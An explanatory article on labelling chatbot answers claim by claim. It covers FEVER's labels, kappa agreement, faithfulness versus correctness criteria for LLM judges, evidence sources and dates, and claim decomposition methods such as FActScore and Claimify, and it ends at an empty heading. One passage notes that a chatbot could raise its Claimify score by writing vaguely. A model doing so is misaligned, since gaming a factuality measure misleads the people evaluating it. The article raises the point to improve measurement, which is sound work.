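# Labelling answers as true, false, partially true, conditionally true or unverifiable

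## What a truth label says, and why two labels are not enough

Truth labelling means giving each statement in a text a separate verdict, such as "true" or "false". Newspaper fact-checkers do this with politicians' speeches. Researchers do it with the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a model can put a correct date and an invented anecdote in the same paragraph, and a single verdict on the paragraph would not show which was which. They then use the share of statements that receive each verdict to measure how truthful the model is. The people who choose the verdicts are called annotators, each statement that receives a verdict is a claim, and the available verdicts form the label set.

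Labelling a claim mostly involves reading. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check each claim taken from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each annotator read the question and the full answer, then opened up to ten web pages in a fixed order, stopping once a page was enough to decide the label. The annotator then recorded the label, the link and the deciding passage. One claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. A page stated that users currently pay nothing, so the claim was labelled refuted as of 15 February 2026. The date matters because Japan could start charging later. Each judgement took about three minutes on average, and the three judgements for a claim cost about $7.50 in total.

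A plain true/false choice does not fit many of the claims in the finished dataset. Of the 1,913 claims, 929 were labelled supported and 250 refuted. The remaining 734, or 38%, got neither verdict. For 559 of them, the pages did not contain enough evidence to decide, and the other 175 were not the sort of statement that evidence can settle. Only two claims had no page to look at, so empty searches explain almost none of this. A wider search would probably settle some of the 559, since the annotators could use only pages from an approved list of sites, but it would not help with the 175.

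### An answer with six claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the boiling point of water and gets this (invented) answer, cut here into its claims:

1. "Water boils at 100 °C."
2. "Adding salt lowers the boiling point."
3. "In 1742 Anders Celsius set boiling at 100 and freezing at 0."
4. "I think water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest."
5. "He had the idea on a winter walk."
6. "His is the most sensible scale."

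Now give the annotator two labels, "true" and "false", and no others.

Claim 2 is easy to label as false, because salt raises the boiling point of water. Dissolving 29.2 grams of table salt in a kilogram of water raises it by half a degree, according to the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Boiling and Freezing Points of Pure and Salty Water* (2007). In dilute solutions the rise is proportional to the concentration, so even a pinch of salt raises the boiling point slightly.

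Claim 1 looks just as easy to label if the annotator reads only one source. HyperPhysics' *Boiling Point Elevation in Solutions*, a university reference page, gives the boiling point of pure water as 100 °C without qualification. Live Science's *What's the highest temperature water can freeze* gives the same figure but adds that it is "not always true", because water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner. At 1,900 metres it boils at about 93 °C. Uppsala University's *History of the Celsius temperature scale* credits Celsius with measuring how boiling depends on air pressure and with a rule for correcting the result. With only two labels, the annotator has no reason to choose between "true", which assumes the chatbot meant sea-level pressure, and "false", which implies the chatbot should have said so.

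Claim 3 has the right man, year and pair of fixed points, but the numbers are backwards. Celsius's own thermometer, shown in Uppsala University's *Anders Celsius*, had 100 degrees at freezing and 0 at boiling. MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, dates the reversed scale at the Uppsala observatory to 1747, after his death. Most people would probably call the claim false, since the numbers are its main point, but smaller errors are harder to judge this way. For *NewsBench* (2026), experts labelled claims in AI-written news reports, and the project reviewed over 200 cases where the experts had marked a claim true and an automatic judge had marked it false. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was open to real dispute. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme expired, when some remained. An annotator with only two labels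 has to decide how much of a claim can be wrong before the whole claim counts as false, and different annotators will set different thresholds.

The Everest claim is close to right. *Into Thick(er) Air?* (Matthews, Perry and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the air pressure on the summit from 1979 to 2019 and found a mean of 331 hectopascals, with extremes of 309 and 343. By standard vapour-pressure tables, water boils at about 71 °C at the mean pressure and at roughly 70 to 72 °C across the whole range. Live Science gives 68 °C. "True" is therefore a reasonable label if "about" allows for a difference of a degree or two, but the chatbot did not say how much it allows for. Because the sentence includes "I think", it also reports an opinion if taken literally, and it would be true of any speaker who held that opinion, even one who had the temperature badly wrong.

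There is no known evidence for or against the walk in claim 5, which is made up for this example. According to Uppsala University, Celsius compared thermometers from 1722 onwards, found none reliable, and built his own scale after much testing. That does not rule out a walk. An annotator with only two labels must either mark the claim false, treating missing evidence as disproof, or mark it true on the chatbot's word alone.

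Claim 6 is a value judgement. People can argue for or against the Celsius scale, but without an agreed standard of "sensible" they have no way to check the claim.

So a true/false choice works for one claim in six. For the other five, the annotator will still have to pick a label to complete the form, and that label will partly depend on a decision that nobody wrote down.

### Three questions behind one verdict

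Much of the trouble comes from using one label to answer three separate questions: whether the claim is true, whether the evidence shows it, and how firmly the speaker said it.

The first two questions have different answers for claim 5. Either Celsius had the idea on a winter walk or he did not, so the first question has an answer even if nobody will ever learn it. The answer to the second is that the evidence shows nothing either way. Annotation rules can widen this difference. Under the guidelines of Niwa and colleagues, annotators mark a claim that denies an event as supported if none of the candidate pages reports the event. By that rule, "He did not have the idea on a winter walk" is labelled as supported, while "He had the idea on a winter walk" is labelled "not enough information". The two labels are inconsistent as verdicts on truth, because if the denial is true then the original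 claim is false. They make sense only as a record that annotators found no report of the walk in the pages they searched.

Linguists have their own tradition of annotating how firmly a speaker states something, which is a matter of wording. They often call this property "factuality", a word that AI researchers tend to use for truth. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, warn readers not to confuse the two. They describe FactBank, a 2009 collection of news texts whose annotators marked whether each source presented an event as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. Another value covered cases the text leaves open. The annotators had to ignore what they knew about the world. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) gives similar instructions, in which "might" or "could" means the author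 considers an event probably true, and an event the author reports without committing to it is labelled "unknown".

Such a scale measures the speaker's commitment, meaning how strongly the speaker presents a claim as true. Claim 2 is false but gets the highest possible score because the chatbot stated it flatly, while claim 4 is nearly right and scores lower. This becomes a problem when someone infers commitment from a truth label, or truth from a commitment score. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents one such mistake in a system of several cooperating AI agents. An automatic judge that looked for statements conflicting with the facts blamed agents for errors they had only reported a teammate making.

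### FEVER's three labels

Most later schemes are variations on a label set from 2018. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them on purpose, for example by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. In a separate pass, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia and chose one of three labels:

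- **Supported**: sentences in Wikipedia show the claim to be right.
- **Refuted**: sentences in Wikipedia show it to be wrong.
- **Not enough information**: nothing in Wikipedia does either.

Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false", reasoning that Wikipedia is not the only source worth considering. Their labels answer the second of the three questions but not the first.

The annotator read the claim, then went through the introduction of the relevant Wikipedia page sentence by sentence, highlighting any that bore on the claim. If a highlighted sentence was enough to decide the claim, the annotator chose "supports" or "refutes". If it wasn't, the annotator added as few sentences from linked pages as were needed. An annotator who reached the end of the page without finding evidence chose "not enough information". Annotators could use common-sense reasoning but not outside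 knowledge, and the suggested limit was two to three minutes per claim.

For doubtful cases there was a general guideline. The annotator was to imagine having only the selected sentences, and to ask whether they gave stronger reason to believe the claim true or stronger reason to believe it false. An annotator who was still unsure was to ask what further information would decide it. That sounds like a balance: whichever side weighs more wins. (The main text of the paper has "strong reason" on the supported side, where the appendix has "stronger", and a strong reason is a higher bar than a merely stronger one.)

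In practice, a balance of evidence against a claim was not enough to label it "refuted". A Wikipedia sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer surely gives more reason to doubt the claim "Shakira is Canadian" than to believe it. Yet Thorne and colleagues wanted "not enough information" here, because a person can hold two citizenships, and they told annotators to err on the side of caution. Something like a record of a refused citizenship application would have justified "refuted". One careful person following the guideline and another following the Shakira ruling could therefore label the same claim differently.

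With FEVER's labels, claim 5 now fits under "not enough information", and claim 2 is still refuted. Claim 3 would also be refuted, and the label wouldn't show that its year and inventor are correct. The label for claim 1 would depend on whether the annotator highlighted a sentence with the 100 °C figure or one about air pressure. The other two claims would be very unlikely to get into the dataset. FEVER's claim writers had instructions to avoid cautious wording such as "might be", which rules out "I think" and "about". Annotators could also flag claims as ambiguous, and they later agreed among themselves to flag words like "many", "popular" and "famous". They would surely have flagged "most sensible" too. Flagging for vagueness or ambiguity removed 6.63% of the claims. That is fair when one writes the claims oneself, but a chatbot's answer already contains hedges and opinions, and somebody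 has to label them or decide to leave them out.

Later schemes therefore tend to keep the three labels and add more. Niwa and colleagues added "unevaluable" for opinions and other statements that no evidence could settle. *TSVer* (2025), a set of 304 claims to check against statistical time series, has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, uses thirteen labels.

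The choice can change a good part of a dataset. When the annotators for *VISTA* (2025) relabelled chatbot dialogues from existing benchmarks, they changed the original labels in 26.4% of the turns. In 86.7% of those turns, they chose "unverifiable" where the original dataset had treated the turn as verifiable. Of these 52 turns, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted factual claims, and 18 were mostly opinion or expressions of uncertainty. Claims 5 and 6 would both be labelled "unverifiable", for quite different reasons.

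### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Annotators are likely to disagree when a label set leaves decisions to them, and the usual test is to have several people label the same claims. They may differ for many reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) illustrates some of these with a true/false/unverifiable task. Given "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", one annotator picks "unverifiable" and another picks "false", and both repeat their choice on a second try. Given "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth", a single annotator gets it right the first time and wrong the second, perhaps from tiredness. Better definitions might help resolve the disagreement about coffee, but they will not prevent mistakes like the one about Venus.

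The obvious measure is the share of claims on which two annotators chose the same label. It flatters them, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and negative values are possible. Chance agreement for two annotators is the sum, over all labels, of the share of claims the first gave that label times the share the second gave it. If both mark 90% of claims true and 10% false, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 92% of the claims, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84.

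The correction for chance is also large in real data. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), one annotator and an automatic system gave the same label to 79.7% of 261 claims, and kappa was 0.58. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement.

This two-person version is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa extends it to several annotators. It counts how many pairs of annotators agree on each claim and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 FEVER claims and reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.6841, which they considered encouraging given the task's complexity. They sampled only from claims that annotators had not skipped, so vague claims had already been filtered out.

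## Deciding what counts as true: reference answers, sources and dates

Before labelling anything, an annotator needs an evidence standard, which is a rule about which sources count and how much evidence they must provide before the annotator may call a claim true or false. Researchers who test chatbots often adopt a standard without discussing it, because their test sets already come with a short reference answer to each question. For "The River Yarra flows through which city?" the reference answer is "Melbourne". An annotator, or more often a program, compares the chatbot's answer with that word and either passes the answer or labels it a "hallucination", the usual name for a false or invented statement by a language model.

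One model answered that the Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This is true, but the reference answer does not mention Victoria. Whether the addition counts against the model depends on what the label is meant to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) argues that many test sets do not specify this, and that automatic judges can measure something their users did not intend.

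### Support from the reference, or truth

They separate two criteria:

- **Reference faithfulness**: an answer fails if the reference does not support every claim in it.
- **Factual correctness**: an answer fails only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is false.

In symbols, let *a* be the answer, *R* the reference and *c* a claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 means "hallucination":

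y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or has verifiable(c) and not true(c)

Here verifiable(c) means that the claim is specific and factual, such as a name, date or number, and true(c) means that the annotators judged it correct. The criteria differ so much in practice because a short reference often leaves claims unsupported but rarely contradicts them. For example, the reference "Melbourne" supports almost no other claim about the Yarra and contradicts very few.

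There are four cases to compare. The last answer below is the real one, shortened, and the others are invented to match it:

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne." | passes | passes |
| "Melbourne, founded in 1950." (a false date) | fails | fails |
| "Sydney." | fails | fails |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria." | fails | passes |

The answer with the false date would pass under the rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark. An answer that is right on the main point but partly inaccurate keeps the label "no hallucination", and the annotator writes out the inaccurate words separately. Labelling each claim separately mostly removes the disagreement over such answers, since "Melbourne" can then be true and "founded in 1950" false. Annotators still have to choose between faithfulness and correctness when they label a lone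 claim about Victoria.

The formula for factual correctness also conflicts with the written instructions when nobody can settle a claim. For example, claim 5 of the boiling-point answer is that Celsius had his idea on a winter walk. Under the formula, the answer fails because this is a fairly specific factual claim that no annotator could judge correct. Under the instructions, the claim passes because, when the reference leaves a claim open, an annotator fails it only if outside evidence shows it to be false. Many people want a hallucination label to cover invented anecdotes, so anyone who adopts this criterion needs an explicit rule for them.

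### What happens when a judge gets the other criterion

To measure how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal parts from three test sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models answered every question, which gave 900 question-answer pairs. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and checking outside sources when the reference was not enough to judge a claim. The annotator labelled 401 answers as containing a hallucination and 499 as free of them.

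A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs. The two annotators agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Kappa was lower on TruthfulQA (0.690) than on HotpotQA (0.832), although the intervals for the separate test sets are wide. People can evidently apply this criterion fairly consistently, at least to short answers.

Seven language models then judged the same 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. Another defined it as a contradiction or a false specific detail, with a warning that "absent from the reference" does not mean "contradicted by the reference". The table shows each judge's total errors across the three sets of answers, taking the first annotator's labels as correct.

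| Judge | Correct answers failed, of 499 (faithfulness → correctness prompt) | Wrong answers passed, of 401 (faithfulness → correctness prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

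With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. On Mistral-7B's answers, its kappa with the annotator was 0.021, hardly better than chance, and the other prompt raised it to 0.619. Every judge also accepted more wrong answers with the other prompt. For most of them this increase was small compared with the improvement, but Llama-3-8B accepted 260 of the 401 wrong answers, and its kappa fell on two of the three sets.

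Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. Its kappa was already between 0.69 and 0.74 with the faithfulness prompt, which told the judge to use the reference as ground truth and ignore outside knowledge. It was arguably applying factual correctness when the prompt asked for something else. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt more literally, so its kappa was far lower. A researcher who tried only one of these judges could misunderstand what the prompt measures.

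The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.409 (terse) and 0.305 (structured) for faithfulness, and 0.714 (terse) and 0.739 (structured) for correctness, so the change of criterion explains nearly all of the improvement.

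They also tested whether the judge was failing answers because of true additions. They took answers that both annotators had passed and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without rewording anything. After they discarded two faulty deletions, 138 pairs remained, with the average length down from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini failed 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the shortened ones. Additions therefore account for a large share of the false alarms, though something else must explain the remaining 32.

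These false alarms are errors only if the aim was factual correctness. Someone who asks a model to summarise a contract does not want true facts from elsewhere in the summary, so faithfulness is the right thing to measure there. The judges may also do worse on ordinary chatbot answers, which tend to be longer. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

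Much of the trouble comes from using one label for both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. FEVER labels the first kind "refuted" and the second "not enough information". Anyone who later calculates a faithfulness score from these labels can count both kinds as failures or only the contradictions.

### Which sources count

If annotators may look beyond the reference answer, someone has to decide which sources they can use. Valjakka and colleagues allowed Wikipedia and general web searches but kept no systematic record of how often their annotators used them, so readers can't tell from their counts how many of the 900 labels depend on a web page that may since have changed.

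Niwa and colleagues fixed their sources in advance. They call their dataset JSFactCheckBench, and its claims come from 170 answers that eleven models gave to 85 questions. Evidence could come only from a list of 1,397 web domains, which they compiled from four groups:

- domain endings that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies
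- 73 organisations that the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association lists
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 domains that appear at least twice as references on Japanese Wikipedia pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

In each case some outside institution had already vetted the publisher, so the researchers did not have to judge pages one by one. But an accountable publisher can still put out a wrong or self-serving page. Company sites, for example, count as evidence about the companies' own products.

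Niwa and colleagues left out blogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for them. They also left out two fact-checking sites because an annotator might find a verdict there. Leaving out those sites makes sense for a dataset meant to test automatic fact-checkers, but a careful fact-check may be the best page available to someone who only wants correct labels.

A language model wrote a search query for each claim to find evidence. From the top 30 results, the researchers dropped pages outside the list and all PDF files, then kept at most ten. They excluded PDFs because annotators would have taken too long to read them, but governments publish many reports in that format, so this probably excluded some good evidence. The searches produced 10,011 different pages, and annotators relied on 667 of them.

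Because annotators stop at the first page that decides a claim, the search engine's ranking can affect the label. If HyperPhysics came first for "Water boils at 100 °C", the annotator would see the figure, choose "supported", and never reach a page about air pressure. All three annotators go through the results in the same order, so they could easily agree on the wrong label. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all the factuality labels matched on 94% of them. But those two worked from the passages the original annotators had picked, so the check covers how people read a passage without testing whether it was the right one.

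### The date

A correct label can also become wrong when the facts change. SelfAware, a test set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took five well-known test sets, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and searched the web for the current answers. As of 19 July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date, depending on the test set, with about 37% out of date for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

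They also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was out of date. Across eight models and the five test sets, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini, which often gave current answers, had the highest rate on four of the five test sets.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Human checkers found that the search pipeline had extracted the right answer from its evidence in about 90% of a sample, so some "outdated" answers are probably search errors. The 64% comes from BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only about half the time. This suggests that the pipeline did poorly there. Still, outdated references are clearly a real problem, and switching from faithfulness to factual correctness does not solve it, because an up-to-date answer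 contradicts an outdated reference and fails under both criteria.

The remedy is to record a reference date, the date as of which the annotator judges the claim. Niwa and colleagues use the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies a time, and they accept only evidence available by the reference date. The answers to 39 of their 85 questions (46%) can change over time, and 21 of those could change within a year. One of these questions is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app.

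They then tested whether six models judged claims better when the prompt stated the date. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages accuracy-like scores for the three labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Stating the date changed the scores by at most 0.063, and sometimes lowered them. Llama-3.1-Swallow rose from 0.458 to 0.521 when it had to find the evidence among several pages, but fell from 0.444 to 0.418 when it had no evidence. The change was statistically significant in at least one setting for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Qwen3-Swallow and Mistral-Nemo-Ja, but in none for LLM-jp-4, GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5.

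So a date in the prompt does not reliably make a model a better judge. The date may have added little because an answer that can change may not have changed since the model's training, and any web pages in the prompt were already current. Recording the date is most useful for later checks. If someone checks the ambulance claim again in 2028 and gets a different result, the date helps them tell whether Japan has started charging or the original annotator made a mistake.

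### A closed list or the open web

In the audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators independently judged claims against up to ten web search results. They also judged the claims from biographies against up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article, which makes it possible to check how much the choice of source changes the labels. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it. The agreement figures count "cannot tell" as unsupported.

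| Evidence | Claims both annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia article | 173 | 82.1% | 0.64 |

The annotators agreed with each other more often when they used Wikipedia than when they used web pages. This is plausible, since passages from one article about the right person leave less room for confusion than ten assorted web pages. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the Wikipedia figure covers only biographies, while the web figure also includes claims from other kinds of answers, which may have been harder to judge.

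Wikipedia, the narrower source, also left far more claims without support. When the researchers ran their automatic checker on biography claims using each source, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported had web support too. For an untrained baseline model, the average share of supported claims in a biography fell from 35% with web evidence to 14% with Wikipedia. The checker may have missed some support in Wikipedia because it searched a 2023 copy in 25-word pieces. The ranking also changed, with two training methods intended to make models more factual scoring below the baseline with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia. Readers can't treat such a score as the share of true claims unless they also know how much the source covers.

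The best source depends on the type of claim. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) cites work by Vladika and Matthes in which PubMed, a database of medical research, worked best for specialised biomedical claims and Wikipedia worked best for everyday health questions.

The open web covers more than Wikipedia, but verdicts that depend on it are harder to repeat. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) looked at claims from AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the open web. For 99 of the claims, the annotators had cited at least one web page. The dataset's archived web documents included every cited page for 39 of these claims and none for 33. Anyone who wants to check the labels on those 33 needs the cited pages to still be online and unchanged. The study also used Wikipedia claims, and a saved copy of Wikipedia contained a complete set of evidence for all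 128 that had any.

People who are free to search anywhere do not search very widely. When the crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) could choose their own sources, they cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often, and none of them chose a search result ranked below tenth. They also often cited FactCheck, a fact-checking site, so some workers probably adopted someone else's verdict. Even in an open search, therefore, the search engine selects most of the sources, and its selection can change within a month.

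A closed list of sources, with saved copies of the pages, seems the better choice for comparing models or for any measurement that others should be able to repeat. Its main drawback is that it leaves more claims unsettled, but researchers can show how many by reporting the share. They can also search the open web for only the unsettled claims, save what they find, and report those labels separately. Someone who mainly wants to know whether one answer is true has less reason to accept the gaps in a closed list.

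Under a workable evidence standard for the boiling-point answer, the labels measure factual correctness as of 5 December 2026. University reference pages, peer-reviewed papers and standard physical tables count as evidence, and the annotator reads all the relevant pages before choosing a label. This standard excludes Live Science, which gives 68 °C for Everest, so the annotator has to compare claim 4 with the 70 to 72 °C that follows from the measured air pressure. The annotator also has to consider air pressure for claim 1, because Uppsala University's history of the scale discusses it, and would miss this by reading only HyperPhysics.

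## Cutting an answer into claims that can be judged

The six claims about boiling water were already separate, but a real answer comes in paragraphs and has to be divided into claims before it can be labelled. Researchers call this decomposition, and language models now do most of it. The division determines how many claims there are and what each one asserts, so a careless one can lead to a wrong label even when the evidence is good and the annotator reads it correctly.

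### Whole answers, sentences and single claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compares two generated biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. Both would fail if each whole answer were graded pass or fail.

Judging an answer sentence by sentence is often still too coarse. The sentences in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If annotators fail every mixed sentence, a sentence with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is wholly invented. They could use a "partial support" label instead, but Min and colleagues avoided it because they thought its definition was subjective and likely to lower agreement. Automatic checkers can also treat a statement with several parts as one unit and call it supported when there is evidence for only some of them,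 which was a recurring error in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

Splitting an answer into single claims loses the connections between events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model list the events in each, and had it retell them in a shuffled order. In one story, a man is violent towards a woman, who then leaves him and goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her evening out seems to provoke the violence, although every event also happens in the original.

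A checker that worked claim by claim scored the honest summary above the reordered one 50.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same model read the whole text, the figure was 64.2%, which is still poor. So if an answer asserts an order or a cause, that link needs its own claim, or nobody will check it.

### FActScore and its successors

FActScore is the historical starting point for most current methods. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score of an answer *y* is

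f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y

and a system's score is the average over the answers it did not decline to give. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Where two annotators labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96%, depending on the system.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but medical advice, for example, would not.

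The bigger problem was lost context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a French population figure that holds for 2026 and leaves out the overseas departments. The shortened claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits both the year and the exclusion. Later methods tried to fix this. SAFE (2024) added a step that replaces pronouns and vague references. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps the time and place inside them, but this means that one wrong year makes the whole claim false.

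Liu and colleagues therefore store the core statement and each qualifier (the year, the exclusion) as separate units, so that a checker can mark only the year as wrong. They tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled. With their main model, the scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. When they scored each statement together with its qualifiers, the error rose to 0.092. The improvement is small, and no single method has replaced FActScore. *OpenFActScore* (2025) still uses the original procedure, but with open models.

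### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The methods differ in detail, but a person cutting an answer by hand can follow the same four steps.

The first step is to split the answer into separate claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", which yields four claims: he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. A good split covers everything in the sentence, adds nothing to it, and divides it as finely as possible.

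Splitting claims into smaller ones has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until someone is checking "California exists". A workable rule is to stop splitting a claim when its parts could not plausibly get different labels.

The next step is to replace pronouns and incomplete names. This is part of decontextualization, which means making a claim understandable without the text around it. "He had the idea on a winter walk" becomes "Anders Celsius had the idea for his temperature scale on a winter walk." Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", where the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could find a John Miller who designs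 buildings, and the checker would then mark the claim as supported using evidence about the wrong person.

The next step is to restore any time, place, cause or comparison that the cut removed. In another of their examples, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false.

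The last step is to discard text that asserts nothing, such as greetings, questions, headings, and lines like "Here are some examples". Some methods also discard opinions and advice, which simplifies fact-checking but hides how much of an answer can't be checked.

A score can change considerably depending on whether it counts discarded material. Min and colleagues' annotators marked about 16% of the facts from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, as irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. The published score of 71.5% counts those facts as failures. Leaving them out would raise the score to about 85%, based on the published label shares.

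### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson built a method called Claimify around these steps and proposed three tests for any such method:

- **Entailment**: if the source text is true, each extracted claim must be true as well.
- **Coverage**: the claims must capture all the verifiable information and leave out the rest.
- **Decontextualization**: each claim must carry enough context to get the right verdict.

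They test the third by checking whether added context makes a difference. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and a search gathers evidence for each version separately. If only one version is supported, the missing context mattered and the claim fails. The Miller case also counts as a failure, because the evidence for the short claim does not support the long one. This test seems better than asking people whether a claim has "enough" context, since John Smith's claim looked fine to a reader but would have failed.

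Claimify processes an answer one sentence at a time. It removes unverifiable content, then checks for ambiguity, and only then writes the claims, with inferred context in square brackets. The ambiguity check is the unusual stage. For example, a sentence might credit AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable farming "at Company A and Company B", which could mean that each company did both or that each did one. If the context mentions that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers would agree that each did one. If the context only calls both companies environmental pioneers, readers would have no way to choose between the two meanings, and Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence.

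When Claimify rejects a sentence, it leaves the whole sentence unchecked, including any clear parts. It rejected one sentence partly because "10 years from now" had no starting date, so the sentence's claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gas also went unchecked. A chatbot could therefore improve its score by writing vaguely, so anyone who uses the method to score chatbots should report how many sentences it rejected.

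Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o did the extraction for all of them.

| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out | Context adequate (Google evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
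| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify's advantage is mostly in coverage. VeriScore is just as faithful to the source but misses more than two fifths of what it should capture. DnD captures the most, but it also keeps nearly everything it should leave out. Neither DnD nor SAFE came with instructions for sentences that contain no factual claim, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The methods hardly differ on context, where about a fifth of each method's claims fail.

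GPT-4o also did most of the grading. The researchers disagreed with its entailment verdicts on five of 80 sampled claims, which is a lot when the top two methods differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The 99% may not carry over to other texts. When Liu and colleagues tested VeriScore on long answers about subjects such as virology and psychology, its entailment was 96% to 97% according to two other judge models.

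### Interpreting first, evaluating second

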